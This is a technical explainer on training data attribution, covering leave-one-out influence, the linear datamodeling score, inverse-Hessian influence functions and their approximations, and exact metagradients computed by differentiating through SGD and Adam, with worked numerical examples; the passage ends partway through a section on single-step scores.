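# Exact data attribution by differentiating through training, and its use as a reward signal

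## What an influence score is and what it is checked against

Data attribution traces a trained model's behaviour back to the examples it learned from. A method takes a training set and a measurement of the trained model, such as its error on one test question, and gives each training example a number for how much it contributed to that measurement. Engineers use these numbers to find mislabelled or poisoned examples and to choose training data for the next model.

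Checking influence scores by eye is unreliable. Park, Georgiev and colleagues point out in *TRAK* (2023) that the training pictures that look most like a test picture need not be the ones that shaped the model's answer to it. They proposed judging a method instead by how well it predicts what the model would have done if it had learned from different data. The direct way to find out is to delete an example, train again and compare. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, traces this leave-one-out measure to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg in 1982. Measuring n examples this way takes n + 1 trainings, which is infeasible for a large model, so an influence score uses a derivative instead of retraining.

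### Training as a function of the example weights

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, the loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the words that came next. The gradient lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. A training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction, which tends to lower the loss on that batch. A training run consists of many such steps, often thousands.

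The gradient changes as the parameters move, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes how. This matters for attribution because an example early in the run shifts the parameters, which alters the gradients of later examples. The classical formula for influence scores contains the inverse of the Hessian.

Now attach to each training example i a weight w_i that multiplies its loss. In the simplest kind of training, a step becomes

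new θ = θ − η · Σ w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ),

where θ stands for the parameters, ∇ℓ_i for the gradient of the loss on example i, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The sum runs over the batch. Weight 1 is ordinary training, and weight 0 leaves the example out. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, use these weights to write a whole training run as a function. The list of weights w goes in and the trained parameters A(w) come out; the architecture, the learning rate and every other choice belong to A. A measurement Φ then turns the trained parameters into a single number, for instance the loss on one test question. The composition

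f(w) = Φ(A(w))

leads straight from the weights to that number, though each new evaluation of f costs a full retraining.

The influence score of example i is the derivative of f with respect to w_i at w = 1, the point where every weight is 1:

τ_i = ∂f/∂w_i at w = 1.

Because this derivative passes through the entire training run, the list of all the scores has the name metagradient. It yields a straight-line prediction for any reweighted dataset:

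f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ τ_i (w_i − 1).

Deleting a set of examples changes their weights from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is minus the sum of their scores (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, 2026). One list of scores therefore gives a prediction for every possible deletion.

A positive score means that putting more weight on the example raises the measurement. When the measurement Φ is a test loss, a positive score marks a harmful example, as Zhu and Cangelosi note in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). The removal effect is the change in the measurement after retraining without the example. It has the opposite sign to the score where the linear approximation is accurate. Some papers define influence as the removal effect and others as its negative, so the sign of a score can differ between papers.

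### What a score may have to predict

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) concludes from recent work in the field that researchers should distinguish the quantity they want to know from the approximation they use to estimate it. An influence score is defined as the exact effect of a tiny change in weight on the measurement, but most users want to know something else.

A model small enough to solve by hand shows the difference. It has one parameter, θ, and training minimizes the weighted sum of squared distances from θ to the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The trained θ is their weighted mean, which is 5 when each weight is 1. If the measurement is θ itself, each number's score is its signed distance from the mean divided by the total weight: −1 for the 2, −0.33 for the 4 and 1.33 for the 9.

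| Change to the data | Change in θ predicted from derivatives | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the weight of the 9 from 1 to 1.01 | +0.013 | +0.013 |
| Delete the 9 | −1.33 | −2.00 |
| Delete the 4 and the 9 | −1.00 | −3.00 |
| Add an 11 | +2.00 | +1.50 |

Every derivative behind this table is exact, but three of the four predictions are still well off. The slope grows from 1.33 to 3 as the weight of the 9 falls from 1 to 0, and a straight-line prediction uses only the slope at weight 1. With thousands of numbers, deleting one would hardly change the mean, and the error would be tiny.

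The effect of deleting a group is harder to predict because its members interact. Deleting the 4 alone raises θ by 0.5 and deleting the 9 alone lowers it by 2, but deleting both lowers it by 3, so even the true effects of removing single examples do not sum to the effect of removing the group. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, note that additivity comes from the first-order approximation, not from retraining. Suppose two documents state the same fact and the model needs only one of them. The model then loses the fact only if both are removed. If a question needs two facts from two documents, removing either document loses the whole answer, so adding the two losses counts it twice. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, treat these patterns as redundancy and complementarity,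 and point out that summing a fixed list of per-example scores cannot represent them.

Training usually passes over the data several times, and w_i multiplies the loss of example i at every visit. One can also measure the effect of a single visit by removing the example from the update at step t only and leaving the rest of the run's batches unchanged. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses this trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect as its ground truth. The same example can matter much more early in a run than late, or the reverse, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) emphasises. The ordinary influence score adds up the slopes of all the visits, so it doesn't show how the example's influence varies over the run.

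An example outside the training set has weight 0, so predicting the effect of adding it means extrapolating from the slope at 0 to a weight of 1. For the 11 in the table, this prediction overshoots by a third.

### Why two runs on the same data differ

So far A has been a function with one output for each w, but ordinary training can produce different models from the same w. A run starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a shuffled order, and a different draw of either leads to a different model. Deng and colleagues also list floating-point rounding and the non-deterministic behaviour of graphics processors as sources of variation, though they found the latter small next to the other errors in attribution. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset as determining a distribution over models, from which each training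 run draws one.

Influence scores also vary with the randomness in training. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, changing only the order of the first two examples of one class. One of those examples had a high influence when it came first and a much lower influence when it came second.

This puts a floor under the error of any prediction. Suppose that runs on one dataset end with a test loss of 2.0 half the time and 2.4 the other half. The best single prediction is 2.2, and it is wrong by 0.2 every time. Ilyas and Engstrom write the general rule for a prediction f̂(w), with averages over the randomness of training:

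average of (f̂(w) − f(w))² = (f̂(w) − average of f(w))² + variance of f(w).

A better attribution method can shrink the squared gap between the prediction and the average, so this gap is called the reducible error. The variance is irreducible because no knowledge of the data removes it.

Single-run attribution predicts how a particular training run would have ended if the training examples had been weighted differently. It removes the variance by holding the starting parameters and the data order fixed, which makes A a function again. Average attribution predicts how a freshly trained model would turn out on average. Ilyas and Engstrom note that perfect predictions for single runs would also give the average, because one could repeat the calculation over many seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices) and take the mean. However, one could predict the average perfectly and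 still not know how any one run would have ended.

A list of the most influential documents in one training run can be accurate for that run and still be almost useless as a guide to another. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, scored the same blocks of training text in runs that differed in seed, batch size or optimizer. Within short stretches of a single run, that run's ranking of the blocks could predict the results of retraining well. Rankings from different runs correlated at no more than 0.09.

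An average is not enough for every decision either. Panda and colleagues imagine two suspect examples. Deleting the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while deleting the second raises it by a full point, but only in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same. Someone who will retrain once has good reason to delete the first, but someone who will train many models and keep the best gains more from deleting the second.

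### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced. It goes as follows.

1. Draw subsets of the training set at random, all of the same size, for instance with 1% of the examples missing from each.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record the actual measurement.
3. Work out the predicted measurement for each subset from the influence scores, without retraining.
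4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by actual measurement, and compute the correlation between the two rankings.
5. Do the same for other test questions and average the correlations.

An invented case with four subsets and one test question:

| Subset | Predicted loss | Predicted rank | Actual loss | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.10 | 2 | 2.31 | 3 |
| B | 2.14 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 |
| C | 2.05 | 1 | 2.18 | 1 |
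| D | 2.20 | 4 | 2.52 | 4 |

With m subsets and no ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(m(m² − 1)), where d is the difference between a subset's two ranks. Subsets A and B have swapped places, so Σd² = 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Real evaluations need many more subsets. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 and retrained several times on each.

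Average attribution is checked against the average outcome for each subset, so each subset is retrained with several seeds, but a handful of seeds gives only a rough average. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows how much this noise lowers the measured correlation. Let λ be the variance due to training randomness divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. With R retrainings per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is divided by √(1 + λ/R), and the rank correlation falls in much the same way. The paper reports a λ of 3.43 for a small image classifier, and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. On the image classifier, a perfect predictor of the average outcome would therefore reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. Single-run attribution does not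 have this limit because each retraining repeats the original seed, so LDS values from the two settings are not comparable.

The LDS depends only on ranks, so it doesn't measure whether the predictions have the right scale. In the invented table, every predicted loss is too low, and the predictions span 0.15 while the actual losses span 0.34. Shrinking the predicted differences tenfold would leave the correlation at 0.8. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two earlier methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, before plotting them against the true losses, because the raw values were not of the right order of magnitude. The LDS alone is therefore not enough to determine whether dropping a data source will raise the loss by 0.01 or 0.1.

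The subsets are also random, which makes the effect of removing them easier to predict. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) argues that removing a random part of a large training set, even a sizeable one, should change the parameters little. People more often want to remove a coherent group, such as everything from one source. The paper tested such groups, from 0.25% to 25% of the data, on simple classifiers. Summed scores tended to underestimate the actual effect, except for groups with a negative influence on test loss.

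A group of training examples can matter a great deal even when none of them stands out alone. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) discusses this effect, known as masking, as a documented failure of additive scores. A random 1% of the data will seldom contain every copy of a redundant fact, so the LDS hardly tests for masking. Subsets chosen by score also differ from random ones, because the top-scoring examples tend to include many near-duplicates. When Heo and colleagues chose instruction data for an 8-billion-parameter language model, standard influence-based selection did worse than random selection.

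### Why a score could serve as a reward

Instead of picking training examples from a pool, one can train a model to write them. The standard tool is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, some procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. When the output is training data for a second model, the reward could be the measurement on that second model after it has trained on the data, but then every example in the dataset would get the same reward regardless of what it contributed. Influence scores give each example its own number, which is positive if more weight on the example would raise the measurement, and larger the steeper the rise. All the scores come from a single training run. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses exact influence scores as rewards in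 this way and calls the method the Dataset Policy Gradient.

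## Scores computed from a finished model

The oldest way to compute an influence score uses the training data and the trained parameters, but no record of the training steps. It comes from robust statistics, the study of how much a few bad data points can distort an estimate. Frank Hampel described the influence function in that field in 1974. Statisticians first used such measures on tiny problems, including one with 24 data points and 10 parameters. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied the method to neural networks.

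### The inverse-Hessian formula

Suppose training finds the parameters θ* that minimize the weighted loss Σ w_j ℓ_j(θ). The gradient is zero at a minimum:

Σ w_j ∇ℓ_j(θ*) = 0.

If w_i rises slightly, the minimum has to shift so that the sum stays at zero. The extra weight adds a little of ∇ℓ_i to the sum, and the shift changes every gradient in it at a rate that the Hessian describes. At w = 1 these two effects must cancel:

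∇ℓ_i + H · dθ*/dw_i = 0, where H = Σ ∇²ℓ_j.

Solving for the shift gives dθ*/dw_i = −H⁻¹∇ℓ_i, and the chain rule turns the shift in the parameters into a change in the measurement:

τ_i = −∇Φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i.

The inverse Hessian converts the example's gradient, which is its pull on the parameters, into a movement. Koh and Liang compare the Hessian to the resistance of the other training examples. In a direction where the losses on those examples are nearly flat, there is little resistance, so a weak pull moves the parameters a long way.

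Koh and Liang average the loss over the n examples, while most later papers sum it. Koh and Liang's scores are therefore n times larger, but removing an example changes its weight by −1/n instead of −1, so the predicted effect of removal is the same.

### The mean of three numbers

Take the data 1, 2 and 9, and let the loss on a number x be ½(θ − x)². The sum of the losses is smallest at the mean, θ* = 4. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so H = 3. The gradient of the loss on the 9 is 4 − 9 = −5. With θ itself as the measurement, ∇Φ = 1 and the score of the 9 is

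τ = −1 · (1/3) · (−5) = 5/3.

The 1 and the 2 have scores of −1 and −2/3. The three scores add up to zero, as they must at any minimum, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor does not move the minimum.

The formula predicts that removing the 9 will lower the mean by 1.67, but the mean actually falls by 2.5, from 4 to 1.5. The formula is wrong because it divides the pull of 5 by the Hessian of all three losses, which is 3. The two remaining losses have a total curvature of 2, and dividing 5 by 2 gives the correct answer.

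For n numbers with mean m, the score of x is (x − m)/n, while removing x lowers the mean by (x − m)/(n − 1). The predicted change is therefore (n − 1)/n times the actual change, a ratio of 0.67 for three numbers, 0.99 for a hundred and 0.999999 for a million. The error for removing a single number vanishes as the dataset grows. But when k numbers are removed, the ratio is (n − k)/n, so a prediction for removing a tenth of the data is 10% too small however large the dataset is.

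### What fails in a neural network

The derivation assumes that the loss is convex (it curves upwards in every direction), that it has only one minimum, and that training ends exactly there. These assumptions hold for the mean and for simple classifiers such as logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters, but none of them holds for a typical neural network.

Engineers usually stop training before the gradient reaches zero, either to save computation or because further training would make the model worse on new data. The equation at the start of the derivation is then false. The loss may also curve downwards in some directions, where the inverse Hessian predicts movement the wrong way. Finally, a network with more parameters than examples usually has many equally good minima. If the loss is flat in some direction, the curvature in that direction is zero and the Hessian has no inverse.

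The standard fix is damping, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction before inverting. With λ = 0.01, the multiplier on the pull barely changes in a direction of curvature 10, from 0.1 to 0.0999. It drops from 1,000 to 91 in a direction of curvature 0.001, and from infinity to 100 in a flat direction.

Damping alone fixes negative curvature only if λ is large enough. Most recent work therefore also replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which treats the network's outputs as linear functions of the parameters near their trained values:

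G = average of Jᵀ H_out J.

J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and H_out is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. Common losses are convex in the outputs, so G never has negative curvature and G + λI, where I is the identity matrix, always has an inverse.

### The proximal Bregman response

These repairs make the formula computable but change what it measures. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the mismatch between the scores and the results of actual retraining into five parts.

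| Part of the mismatch | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the original initial parameters, while the formula describes a minimum near the trained ones |
| Proximity gap | Damping holds the parameters close to their trained values |
| Non-convergence gap | Further training improves the fit to all the other examples too, which has nothing to do with the removed one |
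| Linearization error | The formula extends a straight line from weight 1 to weight 0 |
| Solver error | Software inverts the curvature matrix only approximately |

In the neural networks they tested, the three gaps made up most of the mismatch, and the linearization and solver errors were small. They concluded that the scores are a good approximation to something other than retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response. For the removal of an example z from a model with trained parameters θ_s, it is the θ that minimizes

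(1/n) [Σ D_i(θ) − ℓ_z(θ)] + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ_s‖².

D_i is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the model's output on training example i has moved from its output at θ_s. For the squared loss, it is half the squared distance between the two outputs. The first term keeps the model's outputs on the training set roughly as they are, the second raises the loss on z, and the third keeps the parameters near θ_s.

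The proximal Bregman response describes how a finished model would change if its fit to one training example were undone while everything else changed as little as possible. Retraining gives the model that training would have produced without that example. For the mean of 1, 2 and 9 without damping, both methods give 1.5 when the 9 is removed, because training had reached a unique minimum. In a neural network, the two results can differ greatly.

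D_i has zero slope at the trained outputs, so its second derivative with respect to the parameters is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix. *Steering by Influence* (2026) concludes that the damped formula gives the exact influence on the proximal Bregman response, not an approximation.

Bae and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits by removing single examples from the training sets of five networks. The predicted changes in test loss had correlations of −0.55 to 0.45 with the results of retraining from scratch, but 0.81 to 0.99 with the proximal Bregman response. Each value is rough because they removed only 20 examples per network, but the contrast is large. Koh and Liang had earlier found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small image network, but they had continued training from the finished parameters with an example missing instead of retraining from scratch.

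How much this matters depends on the use. Bae and colleagues argue that finding mislabelled examples doesn't require an exact forecast of retraining, and that a good score should leave out the effects of longer training. But someone deciding whether to drop a data source from the next training run does need an exact forecast. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response but left open how well that response captures what happens in training. They expected it to miss large reorganizations inside a network. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still introduces the proximal Bregman response as the remedy for the original formula's poor performance in practice. The alternative is to compute scores along the training run.

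### Inverting a matrix too large to store

A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. For a billion parameters, the matrix alone would fill two million terabytes at two bytes per entry.

The formula requires only the product of the inverse with one vector, ∇Φ. One computes s = (G + λI)⁻¹∇Φ once per measurement, and the score of each example is then −s · ∇ℓ_i. Multiplying the curvature matrix by a vector takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require writing out the matrix.

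**Iterative solvers** find s by repeating this multiplication. The method of conjugate gradients goes through the whole training set at every step. Koh and Liang found a stochastic method, now usually known as LiSSA, considerably faster because each step uses only a small sample of the data. For a vector v, it starts from r = v and repeats

r ← v + (I − α(G + λI)) r,

after which αr approximates the answer. The constant α keeps the steps small enough to converge. With one parameter, a damped curvature of 0.5, v = 1 and α = 1, r takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. With a curvature of 0.01, it takes about 460 steps to come within 1% of the answer. Large models have many directions of low curvature, so LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, and a new measurement means starting again. Stopping early leaves r too small in exactly these directions, which has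 the same effect as extra damping.

**K-FAC** (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the matrix with one that is easy to invert. Consider a layer of the network with M inputs and P outputs. The gradient of its parameters on one example is the product of two shorter vectors, the layer's inputs a and the error signal δ that arrives from the layers above. K-FAC makes two simplifications:

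1. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of the curvature matrix.
2. It treats a and δ as statistically independent, so the block is the Kronecker product of an M × M matrix, the average of aaᵀ, and a P × P matrix, the average of δδᵀ. (A Kronecker product multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other.)

The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of its factors' inverses. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, while the two factors have a million each.

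**EK-FAC** (eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC) keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. Damping then just adds λ to each of these values. Fitting the matrices takes a lot of computation, but it is done only once, and each later measurement needs only matrix multiplications. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For simplicity, they scored only the parameters of the multilayer perceptron layers, which make up most of a language model, and treated the rest as fixed. Their scores matched the proximal Bregman response about as well as LiSSA's did and took far less time over several measurements. Unlike LiSSA, EK-FAC has an error that more computation can't remove, because the true curvature doesn't have the structure EK-FAC assumes.

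**TRAK** shrinks the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient g_i, which has p entries, by a random matrix and keeps a vector φ_i with only k entries. Random projection roughly preserves dot products between vectors, so the short vectors can stand in for the long ones. As *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the formula, the score of example i for a test example z is

φ(z)ᵀ (Σ φ_j φ_jᵀ)⁻¹ φ_i q_i.

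The matrix in brackets replaces the Hessian and has only k × k entries. The gradients are of the model's output, not its loss. The factor q_i is one minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so an example that the model already gets right with near certainty has hardly any influence. Storing the random matrix would take more than a terabyte for 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, so Park and colleagues generate its entries as needed instead.

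**The gradient dot product** omits the Hessian, so the score is −∇Φ · ∇ℓ_i. This treats the curvature as equal in all directions. Suppose an example's loss gradient is the same size for two parameters, one with curvature 100 and the other with curvature 1. The inverse Hessian moves the second parameter a hundred times as far as the first, while the dot product treats both as moving the same distance.

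In Koh and Liang's simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s, leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training image of a 7 appear to help with a test image of a 7, though many did harm. Grosse and colleagues found that, on all their tasks, the dot product agreed less with the proximal Bregman response than EK-FAC did. For a language model with 810 million parameters, the texts that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with the query, but those that the dot product ranked highest had no visible connection to it.

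Using only some of the layers reduces the computation further. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) found that the middle attention layers were better for detecting harmful training examples than the first layers, which earlier work had recommended. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly over the layers on average, so using only some of them discards part of it. Vitel and Chhabra also use DataInf, which averages the inverses of many single-example matrices instead of inverting their average. For curvatures of 1 and 3, DataInf gives 0.67, while inverting the average gives 0.5. The error is smaller when a model has few trainable parameters, as in LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training only small added matrices.

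### Storage and memory

Once the inverse can be applied quickly, most of the compute goes to calculating the gradients of the training examples. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining, and a naive implementation would repeat it for every query. Grosse and colleagues first tried scoring only the 10,000 texts with the greatest word overlap with the query, but this filter misses influence between texts that share an idea but few words. They then compressed the query gradients so that hundreds fit in memory together, computed each training gradient once, and compared it with all of them.

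Storing the training gradients would let later queries reuse them, but one uncompressed gradient of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 62.4 gigabytes. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) compress each gradient to about 116 kilobytes in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*.

1. Multiply each gradient by the inverse square root of the damped EK-FAC matrix. After the same step for the query, influence is a plain dot product.
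2. Keep the coordinates along the EK-FAC directions of highest curvature.
3. Within these, find the directions in which the training gradients are largest on average, and keep only those.
4. Store the sign of each remaining coordinate as one bit, plus one number per layer for the average size.

The query keeps its full precision. One-bit storage loses little because it fits sixteen times as many coordinates into the same space as half-precision numbers. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 96 kilobytes per example gave a higher LDS than any competing compression method reached with 1,536 kilobytes. Processing one example for the 32-billion-parameter model takes about a quarter of a second on one current graphics processor, so a million examples would take roughly three days and 116 gigabytes. Retraining a model of that size was impractical, and the researchers checked only whether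 the compressed scores reproduced the EK-FAC ranking, so any error in EK-FAC carries over to the compressed scores.

Memory is also a limit during the calculation, because computing a gradient means keeping the intermediate results of every layer. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ZOIF*, avoid gradients completely and use only forward passes, in which the model processes an example and returns a loss. They estimate the measurement's gradient by nudging the parameters in 30 random directions and recording how the loss changes. A search that also relies on losses alone then approximates s. For each candidate example, they compare its loss before and after a small step along s:

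∇ℓ_i · s ≈ (ℓ_i(θ + αs) − ℓ_i(θ)) / α,

where α is now the length of the step. On a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, the peak memory for finding s fell from 34.4 to 13.3 gigabytes. The total time hardly changed, because scoring the 200,000 candidates dominated it and took 40 hours instead of 43.

Using random directions makes the scores noisy. The error bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters and shrinks only with the square root of the number of random directions. The bound is tighter if the nudges stay within a small set of important directions. He et al. also compute the scores at the pretrained model, before any training on the candidate examples. The gradient there is not zero, so they call the result a local proxy for influence rather than the classical score.

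## Exact scores by differentiating through training

We can also compute an influence score from the training run instead of the finished model. Each update step computes new parameters from the old ones, so the chain rule applies across the whole run. Researchers call this approach unrolling. It works even if the loss isn't convex and training doesn't reach a minimum, because the final parameters depend on the example weights wherever training stops.

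*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* traces the use of differentiating through training for data attribution to *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019). SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the simplest kind of training.

### Where the second derivatives come from

Thrush and colleagues obtain their scores "via higher-order gradients". Each score is a first derivative, the slope of the measurement with respect to one example's weight, but computing it requires second derivatives of the training loss. Every training step uses a gradient of that loss, so finding how the step's result depends on the parameters before it requires differentiating the gradient, which gives the Hessian.

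### The backward recursion

Suppose training takes T steps, from the initial parameters θ_0 to the final parameters θ_T. One step of SGD is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η Σ w_i ∇ℓ_i(θ_t),

where the sum runs over the batch. At w = 1, the new parameters depend on an example's weight and on the old parameters as follows:

∂θ_{t+1}/∂w_i = −η ∇ℓ_i(θ_t)

∂θ_{t+1}/∂θ_t = I − ηH_t

H_t is the Hessian of the batch's total loss at θ_t. Now let a_t be the derivative of the measurement with respect to θ_t. It describes how the final measurement would respond if someone nudged the parameters before step t and then let training continue as planned. The scores follow from working backwards:

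1. Start with the measurement's gradient at the final parameters, a_T = ∇Φ(θ_T).
2. Go back one step and credit each example in that step's batch with −η a_{t+1} · ∇ℓ_i(θ_t).
3. Compute a_t = (I − ηH_t) a_{t+1}, and repeat from 2 until the first step.
4. Add up each example's credits over all its visits.

Written out in full, the score is

τ_i = −η Σ ∇Φ(θ_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ··· (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇ℓ_i(θ_t),

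where the sum runs over the steps t that used example i.

The factors between the two gradients determine how the example's effect changes over the rest of training. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step multiplies the effect by 0.9, so only 0.5% of it remains after 50 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, 95% remains. With a curvature of −1, each factor is 1.1 and the effect grows 117-fold over 50 steps.

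One could also compute the scores forwards, by tracking from the first step how the parameters respond to each training example's weight. This requires carrying a vector as long as the parameter list for every example. The backward recursion carries only one such vector and gives the scores of all the examples together, but each measurement needs its own backward pass.

Differentiating backwards through training requires the parameters from every step, in reverse order. Hara and colleagues save them all during training, along with the batches and learning rates. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the REPLAY algorithm, which re-runs stretches of training to recover the parameters.

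### Two steps by hand

A toy model has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0. The learning rate is 0.1 and the loss is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient is θ − y and the curvature is 1. Training uses example A (y = 1) and then example B (y = 2). The measurement is the final value of θ.

θ_1 = 0 − 0.1 w_A (0 − 1) = 0.1 w_A

θ_2 = θ_1 − 0.1 w_B (θ_1 − 2) = 0.1 w_A + 0.2 w_B − 0.01 w_A w_B

With both weights at 1, θ ends at 0.29. The backward recursion goes as follows:

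- The measurement is θ itself, so a_2 = 1.
- B receives −0.1 × 1 × (0.1 − 2) = 0.19.
- Going back through the step on B gives a_1 = (1 − 0.1 × 1) × 1 = 0.9.
- A receives −0.1 × 0.9 × (0 − 1) = 0.09.

Directly differentiating the formula for θ_2 gives the same scores. A moved the parameter by 0.1, but its score is only 0.09 because the step on B would have been larger without A. θ would still have been at 0 before that step, which would have moved it by 0.2 instead of 0.19.

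| Removed | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| B | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| A and B | −0.28 | −0.29 |

The missing 0.01 comes from the term −0.01 w_A w_B, in which the two examples interact. Its coefficient is the second derivative of the measurement with respect to the two weights.

The score predicts the effect of removing one example exactly here because the final θ is linear in each weight separately. This fails if the run visits A twice and never visits B. The final value is then 0.2 w_A − 0.01 w_A², so A's score is 0.18, but removing A changes the final value by −0.19 instead of the predicted −0.18. In a neural network, the gradients are also nonlinear in the parameters, so the prediction is inexact even for an example visited once. Hara and colleagues bound this error for non-convex losses, using a learning rate that is smaller for longer planned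 runs, but their worst-case bound still grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

On this run, the inverse-Hessian formula gives scores about four times too large. At θ = 0.29, with a total curvature of 2, it gives 0.355 for A and 0.855 for B. The formula assumes the parameter is at the minimum of the combined loss, θ = 1.5, but two training steps covered only a fifth of that distance.

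### Multiplying by the Hessian without forming it

Like the iterative solvers for the inverse-Hessian formula, the recursion needs only the product of the Hessian with a vector. For a loss L and a fixed vector v, the dot product ∇L(θ) · v is a single number that depends on θ. Its gradient is exactly Hv:

Hv = ∇(∇L(θ) · v).

For example, let L = x²y. Its gradient is (2xy, x²). With v = (1, 2), the dot product is 2xy + 2x², and the gradient of that is (2y + 4x, 2x). At x = 1 and y = 3 this gives (10, 2). Multiplying the full Hessian at that point, which has rows (6, 2) and (2, 0), by v gives the same result, but the shortcut doesn't require computing the matrix. Hara and colleagues note that the shortcut takes only a few lines of code in a standard machine learning library.

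Such libraries can differentiate any program built from simple operations by recording the operations and applying the chain rule. Engstrom and colleagues use this to handle a whole training step at once. They take the dot product of the vector a_{t+1}, held constant, and the output of the step, which gives a single number. The derivative of that number with respect to the old parameters is a_t, and its derivatives with respect to the weights are the credits of the examples in the batch. This avoids deriving the Hessian term by hand, so the same code works for any differentiable update rule.

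### Differentiating through Adam

Most language models are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW rather than SGD. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. With g for the gradient of the batch, step number t is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε),

where m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ). These divisions, known as bias correction, compensate for starting both averages at zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. All the operations act on each coordinate separately. AdamW also shrinks the parameters slightly at each step.

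The next step now depends on m and v as well as θ, so the backward pass has to carry three vectors. Let a, b and c be the derivatives of the measurement with respect to θ, m and v after a step. At the end of training, a = ∇Φ(θ_T), while b and c are zero. Going back through one step of Adam takes four operations:

1. Add the effect that the new averages have through the parameter update:
   b′ = b − ηa / [(1 − β₁ᵗ)(√v̂ + ε)]
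   c′ = c + ηa m̂ / [2(1 − β₂ᵗ) √v̂ (√v̂ + ε)²]
2. Combine them into the sensitivity to the batch gradient: q = (1 − β₁)b′ + 2(1 − β₂) g c′.
3. Credit each example in the batch with q · ∇ℓ_i.
4. Replace a by a + Hq, b by β₁b′ and c by β₂c′.

For SGD, q is simply −ηa, and operations 3 and 4 become the earlier recursion. Adam also needs just one Hessian-vector product per step.

The running averages give an example a second way to affect later steps. A tenth of its gradient enters m immediately, and 9%, 8.1% and so on remain at the following steps, so the example keeps moving the parameters after its batch has passed. Its squared gradient stays in v for much longer and makes later steps shorter. Both effects would exist even if every Hessian were zero. Under SGD, removing an example from one step is equivalent to making one small change to the parameters. Deng and colleagues point out that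 this equivalence fails under AdamW, so they derive their AdamW scores from a change to the gradient and track its effect on the parameters and both averages.

### Scores from a single step

If training consists of one SGD step, there are no later steps and no Hessian appears. The score is

τ_i = −η ∇Φ(θ_1) · ∇ℓ_i(θ_0),

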